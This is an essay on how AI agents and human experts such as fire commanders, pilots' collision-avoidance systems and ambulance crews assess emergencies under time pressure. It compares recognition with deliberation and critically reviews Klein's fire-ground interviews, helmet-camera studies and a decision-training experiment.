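# Situation assessment under time pressure for AI agents in physical emergencies

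## The question and the terms it needs

Situation assessment means finding out what is happening, what matters in it and what is likely to happen next. In a physical emergency, the time for this is limited. Suppose a rescue robot enters a smoky flat and finds a person unconscious on the bedroom floor. One way out is the front door, at the end of a hall that is filling with smoke and will be impassable in a couple of minutes. The other is through the living room to a balcony. The robot can act on its first reading of the scene (a kitchen fire, so leave by the front door while it is open), or it can take a minute to compare the routes. The comparison may show that the front door is the worse choice, but the hall may become impassable before the robot finishes.

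Fire officers and pilots draw on years of practice to decide on the spot whether to act on the first match, compare their options, or do some of both. For a machine, engineers have to decide much of this beforehand, including which approach to use in which emergencies. The answer depends partly on time pressure, the rate at which waiting makes the outcome worse or removes options.

### What there is to assess

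The usual account of situation assessment comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied how pilots keep track of events around them. *Unified command?* (Wolbers, 2024) uses her 1995 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a scene, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state into the near future. Endsley calls the resulting knowledge situation awareness. Wolbers wrote true-or-false statements for each level and gave them to Dutch fire commanders who watched a simulated fire in an industrial building. One perception statement was that people in front of the print shop were making the launderette hard to reach. For comprehension, commanders had to judge whether a change in smoke colour meant that conditions in the launderette were getting worse. For projection, they had to judge whether heated liquid containers behind the building could make the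 fire grow rapidly.

Errors can occur at each level, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* sets out Endsley's list of them. Perception sometimes fails simply because the data are missing or something blocks them, as when smoke hides a child behind the sofa from the robot's camera. Comprehension can fail even when the agent perceives every element, if it applies the wrong mental model. For example, the robot may detect the smoke and heat but classify them as burnt food. For projection, Endsley's list includes extrapolating current trends too far. A robot that has watched the smoke layer sink by ten centimetres a minute may expect to have four more minutes, but a room fire can grow steadily for a while and then ignite everything in the room within seconds.

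Projection also overlaps with deciding what to do. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), which applies the three levels to automated vehicles, observes that projection is a large part of planning, since a car cannot plan a path without predicting where other road users will go. Predicting what will happen if the agent does nothing new is still worth distinguishing from predicting what will happen under each action it could take.

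### Deliberation and recognition

Deliberation means comparing two or more possible actions by their predicted consequences before choosing. Its textbook form is the expected-value rule: choose the action *a* that maximises

Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here *o* is one possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action *a*, and V(o) is a number for how good or bad the outcome is. The sign Σₒ means that the product of P(o | a) and V(o) is added up over every possible outcome. An outcome model explicitly represents the possible outcomes of each action, how likely each one is, and how good or bad it would be.

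Situation assessment enters through the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a way of splitting them up that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In a slightly generalised form it reads

P(o | a) = Σₛ P(s) × P(o | a, s)

where *s* is a state of the world that the agent does not control. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot puts the chance of a kitchen fire, next to the front door, at 0.7, and the chance of a living-room fire, next to the balcony, at 0.3. Leaving by the front door saves the person with probability 0.4 if the kitchen is burning and 0.9 if the living room is. For the balcony the figures are 0.8 and 0.3. Let survival count as 1 and death as 0. The front door then scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55, and the balcony 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. The balcony wins. But if the chance of a kitchen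 fire is only 0.5, the scores change places, and the break-even point is 0.6. A modest error in assessing the situation is enough to make flawless arithmetic pick the wrong door.

The values matter as much, and ranking the outcomes is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10, so taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. Whoever builds the robot therefore has to put a number on how much worse a death is than a severe burn, which most people would rather not do.

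Recognition means identifying a situation as a familiar kind and taking the action associated with that kind, without having to consider a second option. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), adopts Herbert Simon's description of recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer.

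Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which grew out of a study of fire commanders, adds a check in which the expert imagines carrying out an action before taking it. This check uses prediction, but the expert doesn't compare options unless the first one fails. Recognition also has a characteristic warning sign called a mismatch, a conflict between what the recognised kind of situation leads one to expect and what one observes. For example, a robot that has settled on a kitchen fire faces a mismatch if the living-room wall turns out to be the hot one, but it has to sense the wall to benefit from this warning. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on AI in emergency medical services, makes the same point about people, who recognise situations faster with experience but still have to perceive the relevant cues.

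The expected-value rule also applies to decisions made without deliberation. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains that theorists offer the rule as a way of assessing decisions, and that a rational agent need not work through it. A robot that recognises the scene and heads straight for the balcony does as well by the rule as one that reaches the same choice by calculation, and it acts sooner.

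### Speed, amount of reasoning and inspectability

Discussions of "fast" and "slow" thinking tend to conflate how quickly a decision is made, how much reasoning goes into it, and whether anyone can inspect the outcome model behind it. Even in humans, speed is a poor way to distinguish the two kinds of thinking. *Defining features versus incidental correlates of type 1 and type 2 processing* argues that intuitive processing is defined by running autonomously, and reflective processing by the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's picture of the real world, which hypothetical thinking requires. In machines, speed, amount of reasoning, and inspectability vary far more independently.

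Aircraft collision avoidance is the clearest case. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that operate mainly in the last minute before a possible collision. The older one, TCAS, projects the outcomes of a climb and a descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then projects the outcome of each available instruction in that direction and issues the mildest one that keeps the aircraft far enough apart. This very fast process is deliberation by the definition above.

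Its successor, ACAS X, compares the possible actions years before the flight. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) describes the method. Engineers model encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new states with given probabilities. A computer works backwards through the model to find the expected value of every action in every state, and the results are stored in a table, which is called a precomputed policy. In the air, the system looks up its situation in the table, interpolates between neighbouring entries, applies some further rules of thumb and takes the action with the best score. From the cockpit this resembles recognition, because a situation goes in and an action comes out, but every entry was calculated from an outcome model that engineers can examine.

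Inspecting a system has limits even when all its rules are written down. TCAS consists largely of if-then rules that any engineer can read, but Katz and colleagues report that changing one rule can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small revisions need extensive analysis.

A neural network poses the opposite difficulty because it may predict consequences without containing anything that looks like a prediction. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. Its designers had given it no model of the game, and it performs only three rounds of internal computation per move. They trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal state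 and found that it represented where it would push boxes later. When they altered those representations, the network followed the altered plan. This showed that it was planning, which nobody could have seen without examining its internal state. However, a burning flat is unlike a Sokoban board, which is small, fully visible and free of chance.

There is a mathematical argument that something of this kind has to happen in capable agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a chain of up to *n* sub-goals, and that succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. From its choices alone, they prove, one can reconstruct the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

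√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. Richens and colleagues use the term only for a model of which states follow which actions. An outcome model also represents how good or bad those states are.

The theorem does not guarantee that an agent has learned rare transitions, and emergencies are full of them. Take an event with a probability of 1 in 100, such as a floor giving way, and an agent with *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1. The permitted error is about 0.021, roughly twice the event's probability, so a model in which floors never give way would satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. Their main proof assumes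 that the agent sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of a world where chance affects outcomes, which is closer to the situation in a smoke-filled room.

Slowness does not prove deliberation. Many current language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to read two such models' final answers from their internal activity while they were still reasoning. On questions that mostly test recall, the answer could often be read almost from the start, and stopping early cut the text by up to 80 per cent at similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, stopping early cut it by only 30 per cent, and the models' internal answers improved as the reasoning went on. *Stop When Reasoning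 Converges* (2026) found that five models produced 41 to 52 per cent of their reasoning after first reaching the answer they finally gave. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also found that the answer usually settles in one sharp step, well before the reasoning ends.

Some of that surplus is less wasteful than it looks, because it is measured in hindsight. A check that confirms the answer counts as redundant, even though nobody could have known beforehand that it would. The measurements also come from question-answering tasks, where the situation doesn't get worse with delay. Still, a robot that spends a minute writing about both routes may have picked the front door in the first second, in which case the person on the floor has waited the rest of that minute for no benefit.

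### The machines and the evidence

The agents are automated vehicles, aircraft systems, rescue robots and drones, and vision or language models that judge from an image or a description whether a scene is dangerous. They differ in how much they decide. TCAS and the airliner version of ACAS X advise a pilot, an automated car brakes by itself, and a vision model may only label a picture for someone else to act on. Endsley's levels fit all of them well enough, and *Humanoid Factors* (2026) also applies the levels to humanoid robots.

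Evidence on recognition and deliberation in emergencies comes from very different kinds of study. Interviews with experienced people bring out the cues they noticed and the options they remember considering, but reveal less about how they reached a decision, because people often cannot explain it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests detected them, but could not at first say how. The nurses identified the cues only when researchers took them through particular cases, and some of those cues were missing from the medical literature.

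Cameras at real incidents record what commanders did and said, in order, so researchers don't have to rely on memory, but they miss unspoken thoughts. Simulated incidents let researchers show everyone the same fire, but they are less realistic. Wolbers's commanders watched videos at home and could neither walk round the building for a better look nor change the course of the fire. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, adds that most research on emergency responders has been exploratory, with researchers observing exercises more often than testing whether a change in method improves decisions.

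Theoretical work can prove, under certain assumptions, when another minute of thought does more good than the delay does harm, but it can't prove that a particular fire meets those assumptions. Simulated agents let researchers run one emergency thousands of times, with and without planning, but the results apply only to fire and traffic as the simulator models them. Perception tests measure whether a model can tell a burning kitchen from a steamy one, and how often it raises a false alarm. A good score doesn't show that the same model would act well or in time.

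Accident investigators can often reconstruct a single failure second by second from the machine's own logs. But they are called in only when something has gone wrong, so their reports do not show how many emergencies the same machine handled well. Operating records do show this, but the events that matter most are rare. Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet transport at roughly one in 650 million flight hours, with a little over 75 million hours flown each year. That is about one collision every eight or nine years, far too few to show whether one avoidance system is better than another. The rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, but air traffic control, training and procedures improved over the same decades, so the collision record alone cannot show how much of the fall is due to the machines.

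## What fire commanders said in interviews about how they decide

In 1985 the US Army paid a small psychology firm in Ohio to find out how experienced people make life-and-death decisions with almost no time. The firm's founder, Gary Klein, decided to study fire officers. The first chief he interviewed warned him that the conversation would be short, because he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down. This story comes from *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by ShadowBox Training, which sells training based on Klein's work.

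*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) draws on interviews with 26 officers, who averaged 23 years' service and each had at least 12. Most described one difficult incident from beginning to end, in an interview of about two hours. The interviewers then went back over it, building a timeline and asking at each turning point what the officer had noticed, what he wanted to achieve and what else he had considered. The 32 incidents were nearly all fires, but included two rescues and a gas leak. They contained 156 decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else.

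At most decision points, the commanders considered only one course of action, which came to mind as soon as they recognised what sort of fire they had. The researchers had expected them to compare options, though only two at a time because of the hurry, and had thought even that a radical idea.

| How the officer decided | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of case | 10 | 117 | 127 |
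| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Constructed a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Klein and his team found only three cases where an officer reasoned from a particular past fire, though they had also expected officers to decide this way. In one, a commander saw a billboard above a burning block of flats, remembered another that had fallen off a roof, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, hundreds of earlier fires seemed to have merged in the officers' memories into general types, such as the ordinary house fire.

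When officers did compare options, a single consideration usually settled the choice. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose a hand ladder rather than the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer. Another, dealing with a gas leak, considered whether to break into an empty house or look for a key. Five of the ten comparisons made outside the pumping station fire took less than a minute. But none of the 18 comparisons came at a moment when the researchers judged a life to be under threat. Of the 39 decisions at such moments, officers made 37 by recognition and constructed a new option for the other two.

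### The pumping station

The table lists one fire separately because it was so unlike the others. At Christmas 1983 an oil tank at a pumping station ruptured and caught fire, with flames more than 50 feet high. Crews from six small towns fought it in a wind chill of −40 degrees, with no water supply on the site and very little foam. They had never seen anything like it, and one of the officers said that their heads were "like stone". For two days they argued and tried things, and they set aside the third day just to plan.

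The firefighters first sprayed foam at a burning tank from a ladder truck on the road, but the truck was too far away and the wind broke up the foam. They then had steel pipes made to hook over the tank's rim, which didn't work either. A team of specialists from an oil company arrived, boasted of their courage, climbed the tank and failed. Finally two men came from another firm, and the fire chiefs saw at once that the men knew what to do and where to get the equipment. The fire took a week to put out.

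Officers deliberated or constructed new options for 12 of the 22 decisions at this fire (55 per cent), compared with 17 of 134 elsewhere (13 per cent). This is probably because people compare options when they have no familiar kind of case to go by, but the pumping station differed in other ways too. The chiefs decided most things in meetings, and some discussions lasted for hours. Klein and colleagues suggest that the deliberation may have had more to do with the group than with how any one officer thought. The fire is also poor evidence that deliberation works well, because the local crews were still failing after days of it and the people who succeeded had experience of fires that size.

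ShadowBox Training leaves the pumping station fire out of its count and reports that commanders made 117 of the remaining 134 decisions by recognition. It describes that fire as untypical and not very relevant to training. It also attributes most of the decisions made in other ways to that fire, but the original figures place only 12 of those 29 decisions there. A company that trains fire officers may have good reason to concentrate on the fires they usually meet. The pumping station is more worrying for an AI agent, because the agent will sooner or later face an emergency unlike anything in its training, and its builders need to know what it will do then.

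### The recognition-primed decision model

The researchers built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. Klein (2008) presents it as a flow chart that starts with whether the situation is familiar. If it isn't, the commander looks for more information. If it is, recognising it gives the commander four things at once: the cues that matter, what to expect next, which goals are sensible, and a list of typical actions with the most usual one first.

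A fire in a plastics factory shows how the four fit together. The commander saw smoke coming from the front of the building (the cue) and took it for a simple fire close to where the smoke came out. The goal was to put it out, and the usual action was to aim the hoses at the source of the smoke. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the heart of the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was further inside. He sent men up to cut a hole in the roof, and they reported that part of it felt spongy. All roofs feel spongy to beginners, so he went up to check, agreed with them and ordered everyone off. The fire was bigger than he had thought and probably right underneath them.

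In the model's next step, the commander imagines carrying out the first action on the list in this particular place. If it would work, he gives the order. If it would nearly work, he changes it, and if it wouldn't work, he rejects it and imagines the next one. When the situation is a clear match and nothing looks odd, he may skip this step and act.

In one rescue, a commander went through the whole sequence, considering four options one after another in less than a minute. A woman had jumped from a motorway bridge and was hanging, barely conscious, from the metal supports of a road sign, with two firefighters holding her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front, but she was face down. He pictured his crew turning her over and saw that this would put all of them in danger, and that fastening the harness from behind would strain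 her back. The next standard device, a strap, had the same faults. He tried to think of another way to use the strap, but all his ideas were too complicated to talk the crew through. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters wear to clip themselves to ladders, which go on easily from behind.

The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was thin, so she slid out of it and fell. Luckily, a second crew had put up a ladder below and caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. A commander who tests an option by imagining it finds only the problems he thinks to imagine, and considering options one at a time doesn't show him that he has missed a better one.

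Klein calls the model a blend of intuition and analysis, with the imagined trial as the analytical part. The commander accepts the first workable option, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. Klein argues that acting on the first match without checking it would be too risky, but that fires grow exponentially and would be out of control by the time a commander had compared every option. Klein and colleagues add that a commander who works this way always has an action ready if he suddenly has to act, whereas someone still comparing options may have none.

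This relies on the first idea being a good one. Klein and three colleagues tested that in 1995 with chess players, and found that the first moves the players thought of were much better than chance would produce. The result supports the model on this point, though fire commanders usually can't see the fire they are assessing, unlike chess players, who can see the whole board.

### Looking and acting

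Most of the skill the officers described was in assessing the situation, and their choice of action tended to follow from that assessment. One chief went to a suspected basement fire in a block of flats expecting burning rubbish, but found flames climbing the laundry chute. The usual response to a fire rising through a shaft is to attack it from above, so he sent a hose to the second storey and did not think of evacuating the building. The fire had already climbed past the third storey. When he saw smoke coming from under the roof at the front, he pictured how it must have travelled up the chute to the fourth storey and then along the corridor. He immediately changed his goal from putting out the fire to getting people out, and called for more crews to do it. He never weighed fighting the fire against evacuating; his plan changed because his understanding of the fire had changed.

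Firefighters call the first inspection of a scene the size-up. In theory they complete it before doing anything else, but the fire grows while they look. At a fire in a restaurant's lower basement, the commander went down alone to locate it, thinking he would be quicker without a hose crew. He found it, but then had to run back up several flights of stairs to fetch the crew. At a factory fire, another commander was walking around the building when he saw flames coming through a wall. He abandoned the size-up and had his crew attack the fire there. As they tore the wall open, they found a propane cylinder that could have exploded if nobody had cooled it. He hadn't known the cylinder was there, so stopping the size-up turned out well partly by luck.

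### The floor that collapsed

The best-known story from the study is its fourth case. A captain led a crew into the ground floor of a house that had smoke coming from it but no visible flames. They found flames shooting up in one room and turned a hose on them. Water on the heart of a fire should cool the room, but this room stayed extremely hot and was strangely quiet. The captain had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered his men out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement, directly beneath them.

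This is a simple example of a mismatch. The captain had judged that the fire was in a back room. A back-room fire that hot should have been noisy and should have died down when water hit it, but this one was quiet and did not die down. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". The mismatch is the researchers' explanation, but it fits his account well, since he told them that the fire "didn't react normally" and that the quietness had bothered him.

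He could tell from the mismatch that his picture of the situation was wrong, but not what the right one was. He could still act, because leaving the building made sense under almost any explanation. An AI agent that detects a mismatch also needs an action that makes sense under almost any explanation, and it may not have one. For example, a rescue robot can't solve its problem by leaving if an unconscious person is on the floor beside it.

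Later versions of the story are simpler than the original. In Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, the whole crew has been standing outside for a minute when the floor gives way. The main text of the 1988 report is similar, but its appendix gives a fuller account. The captain had earlier sent one man, Jack, outside for a rest without the others knowing. A correct reading of the fire got the crew out, but as they left, they shouted that Jack was missing. The captain believed them and stayed behind, and this mistake nearly killed him. He was at the window asking about Jack when the floor of the next room collapsed, and he jumped out.

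It is also a single story, told ten years after the event. The researchers found only three decision points in the whole study at which a mismatch made an officer reassess, which is thin evidence for how reliably experts notice mismatches. Even an officer who recognises the danger correctly may not have enough time to act. In another case, a lieutenant in a smoke-filled corridor saw the smoke lift and then sink again, and recognised the start of a backdraft, an explosion of trapped hot gases. He shouted to his men to get out, but the corridor exploded before they all could. Nobody was badly hurt.

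### How much weight the numbers can bear

The study's most quoted findings are that recognition accounted for about 80 per cent of decisions and that 78 per cent of decisions took under a minute. Both figures need to be interpreted with some care.

The times came from officers' memories. Officers often answered that they had acted "immediately", which the researchers recorded as less than a minute. More than a third of the incidents had happened within the previous three months, but 11 of the 32 were over three years old. A bigger problem, which Klein and colleagues acknowledge, is that they timed only how long officers took to choose an action. They left out the time spent working out what was going on, which they thought was often the more important part. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how long situation assessment took. Officers also found time pressure hard to rate, so the researchers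 mostly inferred it from the timelines. That weakens the finding that nobody compared options when a life was under threat, because the same team judged both the pressure and the method of deciding.

The team did not formally measure whether two people coding the same interview independently would agree. Each incident took three to seven hours to code, and the team relied on reading and criticising one another's work. A few of the report's figures disagree, but by too little to change the overall findings. For example, officers compared options at 16 points according to the discussion, but at 18 according to the table.

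The researchers counted a moment as a decision if they could identify at least two possible actions, even when the officer had seen only one. When officers could think of no alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes suggested an alternative themselves. This definition is bound to raise the share of decisions attributed to recognition, because it includes moments when the officer saw nothing to decide. Klein defends it by arguing that a person makes a decision by committing to one course of action when plausible alternatives exist, whether or not the person notices them.

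One of the house fires supports his point. The commander there sent a hose in through the front door. He hadn't thought of attacking through the back windows, which might have been faster. But when the interviewers raised it, he explained that water from the back would drive the fire further into the house, and then listed the circumstances in which he would do it anyway. He knew a lot about an option he hadn't considered at the time. It is reasonable to count such cases, but the 80 per cent measures how often experienced officers acted without an alternative in mind at points where an outsider could see one. It doesn't mean that they faced a choice and preferred recognition to comparison.

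The researchers also didn't measure whether recognition led to better decisions. They set out to learn how officers decided, though they noticed some errors. The chief at the factory with the propane cylinder also decided, almost at once and with confidence, not to search the building. Its insulation gave off highly toxic smoke when it burned, it was after midnight, and he could see no lights or cars. But someone had been inside and had started the fire with a space heater. The man had escaped, his car was still nearby, and the chief's decision harmed nobody. But the chief was just as sure of himself as the officers who were right, so an officer's confidence in an interview is a poor guide to whether he had read the scene correctly. Kahneman and Klein later examined when experts' confidence deserves trust.

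The choice of interviewees and incidents may also have affected the findings. Seven of the ten fire departments that the researchers approached took part, and some of them chose which officers the team could meet. Only five of the incidents were picked because something about the outcome had disappointed the officer. The researchers also could not interview any captain who had misread a basement fire, stayed inside and died.

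Klein and colleagues anticipated several objections. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had argued in 1977 that people often can't report accurately on their own thinking. Klein's team replied that they had asked officers what they saw, heard and thought at a given moment, and had avoided asking why they did things, which invites speculation. They had also looked first for comparison of options, and asked about other ways of deciding only when they didn't find it. The officers held to their accounts even when interviewers pressed them about options, so they were probably not telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The team had also chosen difficult incidents, which should, if anything, have involved more comparison than routine ones.

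These are good replies to the charge that the interviewers suggested recognition to the officers. They do less to show that the officers remembered correctly, and the researchers offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for their model. Twenty years later Klein was more confident, reporting that recognition generally accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of decisions and that other researchers had replicated the finding. More interviews can show that experts in many fields describe their decisions this way, but checking whether the descriptions are accurate takes other evidence, such as footage from the helmet cameras that later researchers used.

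### Ambulance crews in 2025

Interviews with ambulance crews give a rather different picture. For *From 911 to Hospital*, researchers spoke to 25 American emergency medical clinicians in June and July 2025. The clinicians were much less experienced than Klein's officers. Twelve were basic-level technicians with an average of two and a half years' experience, and the whole group averaged about seven. The researchers also asked more general questions, about how the work goes and what AI might do for it, instead of going through one incident decision by decision. Their coding was more rigorous, with two coders who agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their summary of the interviews is more trustworthy, though the clinicians may still have misremembered events.

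Nine of the 25 said that under stress people don't rise to the occasion but fall back on their training. The researchers equate this with Klein's finding that fire commanders go directly from recognising a situation to acting on it. The comparison doesn't quite work, because the technician they quote in support warned that going by instinct leads to mistakes and that crews "just go off of protocol" instead. Ambulance crews' protocols are written down, whereas the one Klein's chief followed existed only in his head. Klein's team had looked for decisions that followed a simple rule a complete novice could safely apply, and found none.

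Ambulance crews still rely on recognition, because a protocol helps only if they pick the right one. A crew that mistakes a heart attack for anxiety can follow the anxiety protocol perfectly and still give the wrong treatment. One clinician said that doctors misdiagnose heart disease in women as anxiety because the textbook symptoms came from studies of men. Written steps make up for a crew's inexperience in treating a patient, but help much less with working out what is wrong.

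Crews often start their assessment with bad information. Nineteen of the 25 interviewees said reports lose accuracy on the way from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew, and one compared this to the children's game of telephone. In one city's dispatch system, a hurt toe and an amputation are both reported as "injury major". One technician had gone to several calls for abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. Sometimes the radio report and the written notes disagree. Crews have learned to distrust what they hear and check everything on arrival. An AI agent that took the abdominal pain message as fact would start by assuming the wrong kind of emergency. Crews can also miss things on scene. One clinician described getting tunnel vision under pressure, which makes it easy to overlook a cue that doesn't fit.

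Information also gets lost at the hospital end of the journey. Crews keep much of what they have seen and done in their heads until they arrive, and a radio report can cut out when the ambulance passes under a bridge.

Several of the AI tools they want would help with this. They suggested tools that transcribe speech and log the time of each treatment, track where they are in a protocol, work out drug doses, help read heart traces, and check a drug and its dose before they give it. Some also wanted help with diagnosis. They had few suggestions for when they arrive and first meet the patient. According to one passage of the paper, they rarely wanted AI during assessment and treatment at the scene, but the paper's table places nearly all of their suggestions there.

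Nineteen commanders also worried about inaccurate or invented answers, and 15 feared that AI would add to their mental load or distract them. These views are about imagined products, since few commanders had used AI on a call. For the wish list, the researchers had asked them to imagine a system that was always right.

In 1985 Klein's team predicted that people under time pressure would ignore computer aids that offered them options, or do worse with them, but would benefit from aids that improved their picture of the situation. The clinicians' requests for transcripts and event logs fit that prediction, and their request for help with diagnosis partly fits it. *From 911 to Hospital* goes further and concludes that AI threatens emergency work by inserting analysis where crews need to go straight from recognition to action. Its interviews can't establish that, because nobody watched a crew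 use such a system. The clinicians' idea of a dose checker is also a counterexample, because it would leave the crew to recognise the problem and choose the treatment, and would interrupt only if the syringe held the wrong drug or amount.

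## What cameras and simulated incidents show about commanders

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) examined whether British commanders followed official guidance, which was to gather information, consider alternatives, form a plan and then carry it out. They analysed footage from helmet cameras that commanders wore at 33 incidents in the UK, ranging from major road accidents to incidents with little danger to life.

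They divided each recording into three activities: assessing the situation, forming a plan and carrying it out. Cohen-Hatton and Honey used the same categories in *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire* and gave examples of each. A commander who remarks that smoke is coming out of a building is assessing the situation. Saying that the crews must stop the fire spreading, and working out who should go where, counts as forming a plan. Telling a firefighter to search the first floor with a hose reel counts as carrying it out.

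The researchers then listed the activities in order and deleted immediate repeats. For example, "assess, assess, assess, act, act, plan, plan, plan, assess, act" becomes "assess, act, plan, assess, act". Here the commander goes from assessment to action both times, so the probability of that transition is 1. It would be 0.5 for a commander who was equally likely to go from assessment to planning or to action.

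At the real incidents, commanders were significantly more likely to follow assessment with action than with a plan, even at the start, when planning might be expected to be most common. After acting, they usually went back to assessing. When they did form a plan, they were as likely to reassess the scene next as to carry out the plan.

This agrees with what Klein's officers said about themselves, and the evidence comes from a different country and a method that doesn't depend on memory. But on film, a commander who silently imagines carrying out an action before ordering it looks the same as one who orders it by reflex. Cohen-Hatton and Honey accept that commanders may have been planning without showing it. The method also doesn't account for how long each activity lasts, so five minutes of planning counts the same as five seconds.

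Even if the commanders had plans in their heads, their crews couldn't know them. A firefighter who has heard only "search the first floor" doesn't know what the commander expects to happen next, and so can't report when it doesn't happen.

### Dutch commanders and their orders

In the Netherlands, Groenendaal and Helsloot (2016), in *A Preliminary Examination of Command and Control by Incident Commanders*, used helmet-camera recordings from 55 real incidents to examine how far battalion chiefs gave orders to crews and whether the crews carried them out properly. The chiefs could influence the work at the front line but were generally not in control of it. Wolbers adds that most of them gave very few orders, and describes commanders as mainly watching others work and stepping in only when they had to.

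The two camera studies test different things, so the Dutch result neither confirms nor contradicts the British one. But it raises a problem for any study of how commanders decide, because other people may make many of the decisions at a fire. *Situational incident command in the Fire Service* (Hazebroek, van ’t Padje and colleagues, 2015) lists ways in which Dutch crews depart from the official chain of command at large incidents, including starting an attack without instructions from the senior officer. If a crew has already recognised the fire and begun work, a commander who arrives and says little may be approving the crew's decision.

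A later Dutch study of footage, the master's thesis *Relying on ratio or reflex?* (van den Boogaard, 2020), also found the British categories a little too simple. It concluded that commanders' decision-making was far more complex than most theory describes. Commanders often switched between directing the crews closely and leaving decisions to the front line, and the switching didn't always help.

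### Three questions before acting

Acting on the first match can go wrong when one cue is so powerful that it drowns out another. Cohen-Hatton and Honey give the example of a house with people trapped inside. The obvious response is to send a crew in at once, but if the smoke suggests that a backdraft is coming, the crew may need to do something else first. They wanted commanders to catch such cases without losing the speed of recognition, so they taught them to ask three questions once an action had come to mind:

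- Why am I doing this?
- What do I expect to happen?
- Are the benefits worth the risks?

The first of three experiments involved 48 commanders from 11 fire services, with an average of 12 years in command. Half had an hour of standard training, and the other half had an hour built around the three questions. Both groups watched a film of a car trapped in floodwater, split into 11 clips, and after each clip said what they would do next. The standard group also had to say why, so both groups practised giving reasons.

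Wearing a virtual reality headset, each commander took charge of three incidents within an hour: a house fire with a trapped child, a road accident, and a skip fire that spread to a shop. Two of the 48 commanders dropped out with motion sickness. The researchers repeated the three incidents on a training ground with real crews and a fire engine, then staged the house fire in a real burning building.

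Commanders with standard training behaved as they had at real incidents, usually going straight from assessment to action. Commanders who had learned the three questions were more likely to plan first. In virtual reality, they were more likely to follow assessment with planning than with action. On the training ground and at the live fire, they showed no preference for immediate action, but no clear preference for planning either.

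| | Virtual reality | Training ground | Live fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of commanders | 46 | 10 | 24 |
| Times a commander anticipated what would happen: three questions | 11.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Times a commander anticipated what would happen: standard training | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Seconds to respond to an unexpected event: three questions | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Seconds to respond to an unexpected event: standard training | 5.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

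Commanders who had learned the questions also looked ahead more often, which is Endsley's third level of situation awareness. The difference was statistically significant in virtual reality and at the live fire, but not on the training ground, where each group had only five commanders. The question about benefits and risks was the least successful of the three. Commanders seldom mentioned it, and the training clearly made them mention it more only at the live fire.

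None of the differences in response time was statistically significant, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey conclude that the training did not make commanders generally slower to respond. That conclusion is reasonable for virtual reality, where the newly trained group was slightly faster. I am less sure about the live fire, the only setting with real flames, where the newly trained group took 1.2 seconds longer on average. With 12 commanders in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real delay of that size. The timings also cover only reactions to sudden events, such as an equipment failure, not how long commanders took to reach their main decisions.

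An extra second or so is worth taking at most house fires if the decisions get better, but nobody measured whether they did. Cohen-Hatton and Honey say they have no direct evidence of better decisions or better communication with crews. They also tested everyone on the day of the training, so the study doesn't show whether the habit lasts.

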